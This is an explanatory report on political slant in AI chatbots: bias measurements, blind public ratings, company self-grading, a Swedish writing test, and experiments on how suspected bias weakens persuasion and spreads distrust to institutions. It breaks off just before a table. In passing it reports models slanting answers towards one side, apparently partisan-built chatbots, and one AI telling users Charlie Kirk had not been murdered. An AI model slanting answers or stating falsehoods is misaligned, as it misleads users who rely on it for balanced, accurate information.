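The Post had also told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. A critic reran the test on two of the models and published the results. With the Post's instructions, the critic's figures were close to the original ones. The critic then removed the instructions step by step.

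| Answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Rerun without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 16% | 0% |

The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the answer scored as left and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the one scored as right. One question that failed this test was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Most Republicans would also say no, so answering no doesn't show that a model leans towards the Democrats.

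Because of this objection, the 80% figure can't be used to describe ordinary use. Someone who asks ChatGPT about gun control and lets it write three paragraphs will usually see the conservative case. But the word limit can't explain why the models differed, since Gemini had the same limit and fitted both sides into 93% of its answers. Short answers also have uses, such as in voice assistants, so it helps to know which arguments a model leaves out when it has room for only one or two.

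The objection is weaker against the broader claim that GPT-5.5 leans left, because an answer can mention both sides and still favour one. The critic checked for this by having GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 rescore the answers to the mainstream questions more strictly. About 73% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, although only 21% failed to give the right's arguments serious consideration. For Claude, the figures were 30% and 0%. The critic checked only samples of these AI-generated scores by hand. If the scores are roughly right, GPT-5.5 usually presents the conservative case but tends to side with liberals.

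### Asking users which way an answer tilts

Every scoring scheme so far depends on someone deciding in advance what counts as left. Political scientists Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford let the public decide. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed pairs of answers to 10,007 Americans and asked about the slant of each answer. The participants did not know which company's model had written each answer, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. They made 180,126 ratings, about 18 each.

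One question was whether the country should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolition would promote fairness and show that human life is always valuable. Its answer mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and raters placed the answer on the left. One of Google's models, instructed to be neutral, gave strong arguments for each side and noted that the states remain divided.

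*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. When the researchers averaged all the ratings, they could not distinguish Google's or DeepSeek's models from neutral.

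Members of both parties ranked xAI's models second furthest left, behind OpenAI's. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that when the researchers repeated the exercise with newer models in late summer 2025, Grok came out furthest left. The Decoder suggests that xAI trained Grok on much the same data as its rivals used, or even on their models' output, which would explain why its answers resemble theirs despite Musk's intentions.

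Because the ratings were blind, the study measured perceived slant, which is only one part of perceived capture. A conservative who knows that Musk owns Grok might read the same answer more charitably, and a liberal might suspect a trick. That could be why Grok's reputation differs so much from its ratings. A developer therefore can't use blind ratings alone to find out whether a community thinks its assistant is captured.

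The survey gives some reassurance to a developer who wants to please both sides. Partisans rated answers that favoured their own party more highly than other people did, but Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant best. When told to be neutral, the models used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and people saw less slant and rated the answers as better. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models again. The effect on actual use could be smaller, because it is much easier to express interest in a survey than to switch assistants.

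Hall warns that users may see accurate information as slanted. The researchers don't think this explains their results, because they chose topics that depend mainly on values and because both parties saw the lean. On a question about vaccines or election fraud, users could easily mistake accuracy for slant, and a developer that trained its assistant to satisfy the raters might make it evasive about facts. Hall expects that even an "I'll just tell you facts" tone might strike people as biased. He mentions that in February 2024 someone asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done society more harm, and it replied that this was for each individual to decide.

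Such surveys are also expensive, so companies can't run one for every new version. Hall would like to train a model to predict how people will rate an answer, but he told Harrison that models couldn't yet do this accurately.

### When companies grade their own models

Companies have gone ahead with AI graders anyway. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to charged conservative wording. One of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

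- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, the worst of which had scored 0.138. Neutral prompts produced little bias. Charged prompts produced more, and charged liberal prompts produced more than charged conservative ones.

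OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The denominator includes recipes, computer code and everything else people ask for, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one response in 200 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. OpenAI doesn't give the rate among political answers, which is the number a suspicious user would want.

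In November 2025, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* followed with a different design, using 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an essay for the Democratic healthcare policy and one for the Republican. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally thorough and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, the two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

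Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. GPT-5 might have done better with one, although Gemini had none either and scored highest.

Anthropic's test measures how evenly a model handles requests from each party, not whether its default answers lean. A model can write equally good essays for each party and still lean left when asked a plain question about the death penalty. This may be how Grok scored 96% for even-handedness only a few months after Hall's raters had rated it furthest left.

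Hall called both companies' efforts serious, but objected to having AI models grade themselves, because a model with a political lean may not detect it in its own answers. He and his colleagues had also found that AI grades often differed from the public's. He argued that "we don't let students grade their own exams", and that even an accurate self-assessment would not earn trust.

Anthropic had partly anticipated this by checking its grader against others. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness, while agreement in a similar exercise with human graders was only 85%. Anthropic concluded that the models were more consistent than people. But consistent graders can share a mistake, especially if their developers trained them on similar text. The two models also disagreed substantially in at least one respect. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political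 bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one merely said the issue was complex, whereas Claude marked the pair down.

Independent evidence mostly supports Hall's doubt about accuracy. For *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat international conflicts, two students scored 50 pairs of answers without seeing any AI scores. Their agreement with each other was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement with the students was 0.50 for Claude and 0.33 for GLM-4.7, another AI judge. The sample was small, and the researchers chose half of the pairs because the AI judges disagreed on them.

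AI graders could err in either direction. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. A grader that did the same would overstate how far left an assistant leans. Self-grading therefore may not flatter a company, but Hall's point about trust still holds, because someone who thinks OpenAI is captured has no reason to believe a score from OpenAI's own model.

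### A check outside the United States

"Left" in these tests usually means close to the Democratic Party, which would count as centrist or right-wing on some issues in other countries. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models before the September 2026 election in Sweden, where eight parties held seats in parliament.

The researchers combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay, a speech or a tweet, and gave each combination a neutral, a favourable and a hostile framing. This produced 24,717 Swedish prompts for each model and 148,302 responses in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified every response from "only pro" to "only con". The researchers converted these classes to scores from +2 to −2 and averaged the scores for the neutral prompts.

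For example, they asked for texts about whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. Grok wrote 11 texts that were only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 only against. Its position was

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok also supported making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the others were almost exactly neutral on this. So in Sweden, Grok was to the right of the other models on migration, crime and gender. ChatGPT stood out for its caution, writing mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals.

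The researchers compared these positions with the parties' own, taken from popular online voter guides. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but the differences were tiny. Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party, and Claude was exactly as far from the socialist Left Party as from the nationalist Sweden Democrats. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no statistically significant preference for any party.

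The distance measure also favours moderate parties. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text would score 0 on every proposal and come out nearest to whichever party held the mildest positions. ChatGPT's closeness to the Social Democrats may reflect little more than this effect. The researchers had not yet finished checking Gemini's classifications against those of human coders.

Even so, the Swedish result suggests that American findings may not hold in other countries. A similar test in the United States placed every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. The Swedish team suggests that political context explains the difference, since Sweden as a whole is further left. A reply that sounds progressive to Americans may therefore seem ordinary to Swedes.

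A test that uses only writing tasks, such as essays on nuclear power, can still miss slant that appears in other tasks, such as voting advice. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models for voting advice on behalf of 36,300 invented voters in Japan's 2026 election. The models converged on the Communist Party whenever the voter held left-wing views.

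### What a sound test would combine

To test whether an assistant leans, a team would start with questions people in the relevant country actually ask, and have critics from each side help choose the topics. It would test the public product, including its system prompt, and let the assistant answer at its normal length. A separate set of short answers would show what the assistant leaves out when space is limited. Estimating the share of one-sided answers to within five percentage points would take nearly 400 different questions. With 30, the margin is around 18 points, and repeating the same few questions would not make up for the small number.

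The team should ask each question as several kinds of user: one who reveals nothing, one who mentions being conservative, and one who mentions being progressive. It should publish the results for each. It should also use paired requests, like Anthropic's, since an assistant may be fair when told which position to argue but slanted by default, or the reverse.

People should judge at least a sample of the answers, and an AI grader should score the rest only if it agrees with those people about as well as they agree with each other. A national sample of raters isn't enough to measure perceived capture. A developer worried that rural evangelicals see its assistant as captured needs several hundred of them among the raters, and an outside body that this group has some reason to trust should run the test.

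Some test questions should have well-established factual answers, such as whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever. If raters call an accurate answer slanted, the developer learns something about its audience but has no reason to change the answer.

Finally, only half the raters should see the developer's name. If a community finds the anonymous answers fair but objects to the same answers when they are labeled as OpenAI's, rewriting the answers is unlikely to help.

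## What the belief in capture does to the people who hold it

To measure the harm done by a belief in capture, researchers have to give everyone the same assistant and vary only what people believe about it. Two political scientists at Leiden University have come closest to doing this.

### A warning before the conversation

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers chose beliefs that would not all suit one party.

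Participants rated their agreement with one of these beliefs from 0 to 4, discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds, and rated it again. ChatGPT had instructions to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence. Before the conversation, the researchers randomly split people into four groups:

- The first saw only a waiting screen.
- The second read that AI companies try to reduce bias but that no system is perfectly neutral.
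- The third read that ChatGPT had learned from text skewed towards the party they opposed.
- The fourth read a stronger version of this, with facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

In the fourth group, Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Biden. They also saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump at the White House. The facts and photographs were genuine, so the researchers could truthfully present the same company as hostile to either party.

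People who saw no message moved 1.20 points towards the economists on average, while those who read the strong warning moved 0.86. The share of persuasion lost was

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 0.34 / 1.20 = 28%

The 95% interval is 16% to 40%. The milder warning led to a 23% reduction. With the strong warning, the share of people who dropped the belief altogether or switched to the economists' statement fell from 34.4% to 22.1%, so about 12 in every 100 kept some of a belief they would otherwise have given up.

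The even-handed message in the second group changed the result by only about 0.03 of a point, which could easily be chance. People discounted ChatGPT when they read that it leaned against their own side, but not when they read that it might be imperfect.

The milder of the two partisan warnings describes slant that comes from the training text, without suggesting that anyone controls the answers. The stronger one also mentions the loyalties of the man in charge, which is closer to an accusation of capture. But the results for the two differed by only 0.07 of a point, too little to tell whether a belief in capture does more harm than a belief in slant.

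Republicans and Democrats reacted to the warnings in much the same way. Among people who saw no message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them, but the warnings raised suspicion in both parties until the gap was no longer statistically significant. The warnings reduced persuasion somewhat more among Democrats, but a difference at least that large would turn up about 40% of the time even if the parties reacted identically. Reactions also did not clearly differ between strong and weak partisans, or between people who trusted AI beforehand and people who did not.

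The 28% figure is the effect of reading a warning, not of believing it. Some readers will have dismissed it, and others already thought ChatGPT was against them. Suppose, for illustration, that the warning convinced an extra 40% of people and worked only by convincing them. That 40% would then account for the entire average loss of 0.34, so they would have lost 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85 of a point on average, or about 70% of the normal effect. The true share of people the warning convinced is uncertain, partly because the researchers asked about ChatGPT's bias only after the conversation, which could itself have changed people's minds.

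### Suspicious people argued more

Someone who is suspicious of an assistant might stop paying attention to it or argue with it. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested which happened by counting the words people wrote. They also had another OpenAI model compare the transcripts in pairs and pick the one in which the human was more argumentative or, in a separate run, more dismissive.

Each transcript went through about 30 comparisons. A statistical model then turned the wins and losses into scores, much as chess federations rate players. If two transcripts have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that the judge picks the first is

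e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

People who had read the strong warning wrote and argued more, and showed little sign of disengaging or becoming dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the warning made people defend their party's side, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. But someone who has just read that a source is slanted also has an honest reason to test its claims, and the transcripts can't show which motive people had.

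This result is mildly encouraging for developers, because a user who argues is still reading the replies and gives the assistant a chance to answer the objection. However, the participants were paid to finish the survey, and some of them might have closed the window if they had been using the assistant at home.

The strong warning also affected what people thought afterwards. The list below gives each fall in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers normally vary.

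- How persuasive they found ChatGPT fell by 0.31.
- Support for politicians using AI to learn about policy fell by 0.24.
- Willingness to use AI again to challenge their own opinions fell by 0.20.
- General trust in AI chatbots fell by 0.10.

The fall in general trust is small. It would move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of the unwarned group. The warning seems to have lowered people's trust in this particular conversation more than their trust in chatbots as a whole. The experiment did not measure trust in institutions outside AI, such as health agencies.

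### People who already distrust AI

DiGiuseppe and Robison created suspicion in a few minutes, but many people are already suspicious. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) examined whether such people are harder to persuade. They pooled three experiments with 2,594 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. At the start, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7. They also described the theory and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI model that either argued against the theory or discussed something unrelated, and rated their confidence again.

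At an average level of trust, arguing with the AI reduced belief by 14.1 points more than the unrelated chat did. Each extra point of trust added 2.13 points to this effect. A person one standard deviation (1.58 points) below average would therefore move by

14.1 − 1.58 × 2.13 = 10.7 points

The researchers report that figure themselves. A person who strongly distrusts AI would be further down. In the newest of the three experiments the average answer was about 4.3, so someone who answered 1 would be 3.3 points below it:

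14.1 − 3.3 × 2.13 = 7.1 points

On this estimate, strong distrust halves the effect. But the second calculation is an extrapolation that assumes the relationship stays linear down to the bottom of the scale. The slope is also uncertain, and its plausible range of 1.09 to 3.16 gives a result between 3.7 and 10.5 points.

In the newest experiment alone, the slope was smaller and not clearly different from zero. Trust was not randomly assigned, so people who distrust AI may just be harder for anyone to correct. The question also doesn't mention politics or control. This is therefore weaker evidence about perceived capture than the Leiden experiment, although it has the advantage of concerning distrust that people already had.

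One result in *Just the Facts* is compatible with the Leiden result, although the two appear to conflict. The researchers told 132 people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and they still moved almost as far as people who weren't told. The estimated loss was 1.8 points out of 10.9, which could be chance. But a 28% loss would have been only 3.1 points, and the comparison could reliably detect only losses of nearly 6 points or more. Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade you is also different from thinking that it works for your opponents.

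What the AI said mattered a great deal. When Costello and colleagues told it to persuade people without using evidence or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9, making the effect about two-thirds smaller. The partisan warning reduced persuasion by a smaller proportion, though the comparison is rough because the experiments covered different subjects. When asked why they weren't persuaded, some people complained about bias, and others said the arguments lacked depth or evidence.

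AI can also persuade people about politically charged subjects. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested AI conversations within days of the attempt to kill Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with an unrelated chat, arguing with the AI reduced belief by 7.0 points among 472 people with conspiratorial views about the first event and by 7.5 points among 1,042 people with such views about the second. These effects were smaller than those for older conspiracy theories and did not reliably differ by party.

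Whether the change lasts or spreads to new events is less certain. Two months after the first experiment, people who had argued with the AI were less inclined to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt on Trump's life. But about a month after the Kirk experiment, those who had argued with the AI were no less suspicious than others about a church shooting in Michigan. Neither experiment measured whether people thought the AI itself was politically controlled.

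### Chatbots that take sides

Some assistants may deserve the suspicion. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built one left-leaning chatbot and one right-leaning chatbot and had 705 Americans use them to check political news headlines. Each chatbot had instructions to reflect its side's principles and searched only that side's outlets, plus fact-checking sites where possible. The researchers did not tell participants the chatbots were partisan, but they listed some of the outlets, such as The Guardian or Fox News, and coloured the citations blue or red.

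In the first study, 412 people used both chatbots, one after the other. In the second, 293 people chose one. Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after using the chatbot.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, chatbot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, chatbot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
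| True, chatbot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, chatbot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbot's politics made little difference to these changes. People lowered their trust in false headlines about equally whether or not they thought the chatbot shared their politics. The exception was true headlines that favoured the other side. In the first study's model, each extra point of political distance between user and chatbot changed the gain in trust by

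0.099 − 0.051 × *d*

where *d* is the distance between the user and the headline, and all distances are on seven-point scales. For a headline four points away, the result is −0.105. Moving the chatbot three points further from the user would then cost about 0.3 of a point, compared with an average gain of 0.93. For headlines close to the user's own politics, the penalty disappears.

A conservative who reads a true story that helps Democrats will gain less trust in it if a chatbot she considers liberal confirms it, because both the story and the source give her reason for doubt. This combination is probably common when people argue about whether assistants are biased. The second study did not find this pattern, perhaps because most people had chosen a chatbot from their own side. The researchers also measured perceived politics after the conversations, so an unwelcome verdict may have made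 a chatbot seem further from the user's own politics.

Hostile politics caused only a small drop here, whereas a short warning caused a 28% drop in the Leiden experiment. One possible reason is that nobody told these users that the chatbot was biased against them. A verdict on a headline may also feel less partisan than an argument about tax cuts, especially if it comes with links to check. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

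The ChatGPT name alone doesn't seem to put conservatives off. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) found that ChatGPT's feedback on the credibility of headlines influenced people of every ideology and was notably persuasive among conservatives. Credibility ratings attributed to Ground News, a news aggregator, made conservatives less willing to share headlines. Some conservatives may therefore accept credibility feedback from an AI that they would reject from a media organisation.

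An openly partisan label can also make people less satisfied with a chatbot. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. They were most satisfied when it shared their party and agreed. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.80 points lower when a chatbot from their own party disagreed, but only 0.28 lower when one from the other party agreed, so disagreement reduced satisfaction more than the party label did.

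The label mattered more when Kim and colleagues asked about future political discussions with the group the chatbot represented. Participants' willingness to take part in such discussions fell by 0.63 after a conversation with an agreeable chatbot from the other party, and by 0.23 after a disagreement with one from their own. But these chatbots stated their politics, whereas someone who suspects capture thinks the assistant has hidden loyalties, and may resent it more.

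### When suspicion protects people

When an assistant becomes less persuasive, that is harmful only if the assistant was right. In the Leiden experiment, it argued for the view of most economists, so resistance counted as a harm. The fact-checking results show the danger of believing an assistant that is wrong. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot answered correctly. In 34 of the conversations about Charlie Kirk, the AI told people that he had not been murdered.

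Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested whether suspicion protects people from AI persuasion in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, an AI usually argued against the participant's opinion on housing or another political issue. Some participants first read a short warning that AI can sound confident while presenting one side, and that someone can prompt it "to persuade or manipulate". The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%. General trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance.

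This warning worked without naming a party, but the even-handed message in the Leiden experiment had no such success. The wording probably explains the difference. The Leiden message reassured readers that companies design their systems to be balanced and called AI responses "helpful tools", whereas Orchinik and Rand told people that the AI might have a motive. In their second experiment, they also told some people which way the AI would argue, but this added no detectable protection. People can apparently become more guarded without believing that their political opponents control the assistant.

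Guardedness still has a price if people apply it to everything. The first fact-checking study can illustrate this. Suppose a chatbot judges true headlines correctly nine times in ten and calls the rest false. The average change in trust would be

0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96 = 0.74

If a user discounted every verdict by 28%, the figure from the Leiden experiment, the result would be 0.53. The user would suffer less from errors but lose more from ignoring correct answers. With these numbers, a blanket discount would help only if the chatbot were wrong about half the time. An assistant set up to mislead could well be wrong that often, but an ordinary one checking news against published sources probably isn't.

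None of these experiments shows that a warning helps people doubt wrong answers and accept right ones. The Leiden team tested only arguments for the economists' view, and Orchinik and Rand chose issues with reasonable arguments on both sides. To test discernment, researchers would need to give warned and unwarned people a mix of accurate and inaccurate answers and compare how well each group tells them apart.

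### What a short survey conversation leaves out

All of these experiments took place in online surveys, and most measured the main result within minutes. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not follow up with their participants, so the 28% loss might have faded within a week. Kim and colleagues followed up after at least four weeks and found that nearly all of their chatbots' effects on political attitudes had disappeared, so the effect of a warning may fade too.

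Real suspicion could also last much longer than the effect of a warning in a survey. A conservative may have heard for years, from friends and politicians she trusts, that ChatGPT is woke. Every disputed answer then gives her a new reason to believe it. But someone who uses an assistant every day for recipes and tax forms may come to trust it despite its owner's politics. None of the experiments followed people through months of ordinary use, so they can't show which influence is stronger.

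In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers instructed the AI to change participants' minds, whereas a normal assistant mostly answers questions and often declines to take sides. People using a normal assistant also choose what to ask. Someone who suspects capture might keep using ChatGPT for spreadsheets but never ask it about immigration. A persuasion experiment would miss that because it assigns the topic and requires a conversation.

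Distrustful people are probably as scarce in these samples as they are in polls. If suspicion most affects people who refuse to use an assistant at all, these experiments will have understated its effects.

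## Whether distrust of an assistant spreads to other institutions

If a conservative decides that ChatGPT serves the left, OpenAI may lose a customer. More is at stake if she also starts to doubt a health agency that uses ChatGPT, or the official statistics that ChatGPT quotes. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other institutions that appeared to take sides, mainly scientific journals and professional associations.

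### What researchers have measured directly

The Leiden experiment comes closest to a direct test, because its warning about ChatGPT's bias also reduced support for politicians' use of AI. But DiGiuseppe and Robison asked how much policymakers, such as members of Congress, should use AI tools to learn about subjects outside their expertise. Someone could answer "not at all" and still trust her congressman as much as before. The researchers also did not ask about trust in OpenAI.

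Kim and colleagues found signs of distrust spreading from one chatbot to AI as a whole. Compared with when a chatbot from their own party agreed with them, people trusted AI less after their own party's chatbot disagreed with them or the other party's chatbot agreed. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it can't show whether the unexpected responses lowered trust or the expected agreement raised it.

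Neither experiment measured trust in anything beyond AI. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, a small 2026 study, people discussed being interviewed by a chatbot, and one said that an AI interview suggested "the company didn't have time to sit down". People may therefore judge an organisation by its decision to use AI, although this complaint was about a lack of care, not politics.

### When a scientific journal endorses a candidate

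Before the 2020 election, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how learning of this affected people's trust. In July and August 2021, half of 4,260 Americans read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. The table gives the effect of reading about the endorsement in standard deviations, and leaves out the 9% of participants who preferred neither Trump nor Biden.

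| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.854 | +0.108 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.633 | +0.045 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.130 | +0.049 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.161 | +0.016 |

Among Biden supporters, only the first effect was clearly different from zero. Among Trump supporters, the loss of trust spread from the journal to scientists in general, but it was much smaller for scientists. Trust in scientists fell 15% as much as trust in *Nature* on the first measure (0.130 / 0.854) and 25% as much on the second (0.161 / 0.633).

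The endorsement also changed what people chose to read. The survey offered articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants, while the Delta variant was spreading. Among Trump supporters who had not read about the endorsement, 37.1% asked for *Nature*'s article, and the share was 14.2 percentage points lower among those who had. Those who avoided *Nature* could still get information from the Mayo Clinic or a news site.

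One part of the experiment resembles an assistant relaying other people's findings. Participants read a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Reminding Trump supporters of the endorsement lowered their belief in this consensus by 0.046 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. This is only mildly reassuring, because the true fall could be as large as the one for trust in scientists (the 95% interval runs from about −0.16 to +0.06).

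Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who had been sure of one. If assistants work the same way, a scandal would reduce trust most among conservatives who had considered the assistant neutral, because those who had long considered it woke would learn little from another example.

*Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (2026) reports similar results from three later experiments, with 6,281 participants, covering the 2020 and 2024 elections. Trust in science fell mainly among moderates and conservatives. According to Pielke, in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, the studies of the 2020 endorsements also found an increase in conspiracy beliefs about COVID-19. The harm may therefore sometimes extend to people's beliefs about the world, although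 the climate result showed no clear sign of this.

Zhang measured everything in one session, so the effects could have faded within days. The experiment also shows how reading about an endorsement can affect people, but it doesn't measure how much trust *Nature* lost in 2020.

### Politics and trust across 40 institutions

In *Politicization Undermines Trust in Institutions, Even Among the Ideologically Aligned Public*, Clark, Isch and colleagues (2023) asked 621 Americans about a much wider range of institutions, 40 in all, from Congress to toll booth workers. Participants estimated each institution's political make-up from 0 (nearly all liberals) to 100 (nearly all conservatives). They also rated, from 1 to 6, how much political values affected its work and how trustworthy it was.

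Institutions whose work seemed more political were much less trusted (a correlation of −0.76), but their political make-up had no clear relationship with trust (−0.15).

| Institution | Political make-up (0–100) | Effect of politics on work (1–6) | Trust (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarians | 35.7 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Journalists | 34.1 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Facebook | 36.8 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

Participants thought all three were about equally liberal, but they trusted librarians far more. By analogy, conservatives might accept that most of OpenAI's engineers are liberal, as long as they don't think politics decides what ChatGPT says. These are only correlations. People may call an institution political because they already distrust it, and Facebook has given them other reasons for distrust.

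The researchers therefore ran experiments with invented organisations. In one, participants read about Get Outdoors, a park rangers' association that had endorsed Biden, Trump or nobody. Either endorsement greatly reduced trust in the association. The Trump endorsement also reduced trust in park rangers in general, while the Biden endorsement had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

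Even people who liked the endorsed candidate reacted badly. The table shows the share of participants who chose Get Outdoors when voting on which of three organisations should receive $100.

| Participants | No endorsement | Endorsed Biden | Endorsed Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden supporters | 63.5% | 52.3% | 12.6% |
| Trump supporters | 72.5% | 33.3% | 54.1% |

If people react to assistants in the same way, a developer that tilts its assistant to the right will lose liberals' trust without gaining much from conservatives. But attitudes may have changed since 2023. Moynihan, in *Trump has polarized how the public views politicization*, argues that Americans used to agree that politicising public services was bad and now adopt their party's position on it. The side that an assistant favours may therefore object less than it did.

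Trust also proved easier to lower than to raise. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues invented a society of economics professors. When the society discussed how one party's values should shape its research, participants trusted economists in general less, whichever party it was. When it funded efforts to keep politics out of research, participants saw the society as less political but did not trust it more. With real organisations, including the World Health Organization, similar promises mostly did not even change participants' views of how political the organisations were. A developer with a partisan reputation may therefore gain little by announcing that it is neutral.

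### How far these results apply to assistants

*Nature* and Get Outdoors openly backed a candidate. ChatGPT does not, so a user who suspects it of partisanship has to rely on its answers or on what other people say, which is weaker evidence than an endorsement and easier to dispute. But an endorsement happens once, whereas people may use an assistant every day.

Distrust probably also spreads more easily between institutions that people closely associate with each other. Zhang cautions that people may treat *Nature* as representing science as a whole because it is so well known, and that a less prominent journal might do less damage. ChatGPT is similarly prominent among chatbots, so distrust of it should spread most easily to other AI companies.

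An agency that uses ChatGPT is less closely linked to it than OpenAI is, but people can still blame the agency for choosing it. The link is weaker still for a body such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose figures an assistant only quotes. A user who thinks the assistant is captured might conclude that it misquotes the bureau and go to the bureau's own website. Nobody appears to have tested whether distrust weakens along with the link.

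America.gov is a special case. Someone who believes the White House has rigged its answers already distrusts the government, so the distrust doesn't have to spread there from the assistant.

The *Nature* results give a rough guess at how much distrust of ChatGPT would lower trust in an agency that uses it. In the Leiden experiment, the strong warning lowered ChatGPT's perceived persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations. If 15% to 25% of that loss reached the agency, trust in it would fall by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 47th or 48th. This guess assumes that persuasiveness is equivalent to trust and that people link ChatGPT to the agency as closely as they link *Nature* to scientists. For a single warning, it is more likely to be too high than too low, but years of suspicion could have a larger effect.

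### When trust in institutions comes first

Distrust might also spread from institutions to assistants. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a study in Taiwan in which people with little trust in government and companies also trusted AI less. The review reports a similar pattern across countries.

In the United States, much of the distrust is also older than the assistants. According to a research summary from Harvard Kennedy School, Republicans in the 1970s were slightly more likely than Democrats to have a great deal of confidence in scientists, but Democrats now have much more. Conservatives' trust in science had been declining for decades before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

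Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, examined whether trust in government is related to which assistant people prefer. Between February and April 2025, they surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Participants rated DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, and ChatGPT on two five-point scales, one for competence and reliability and the other for emotional trust, such as willingness to share feelings and ideas with the assistant. The table compares people whose trust in government was one standard deviation below average with those one standard deviation above.

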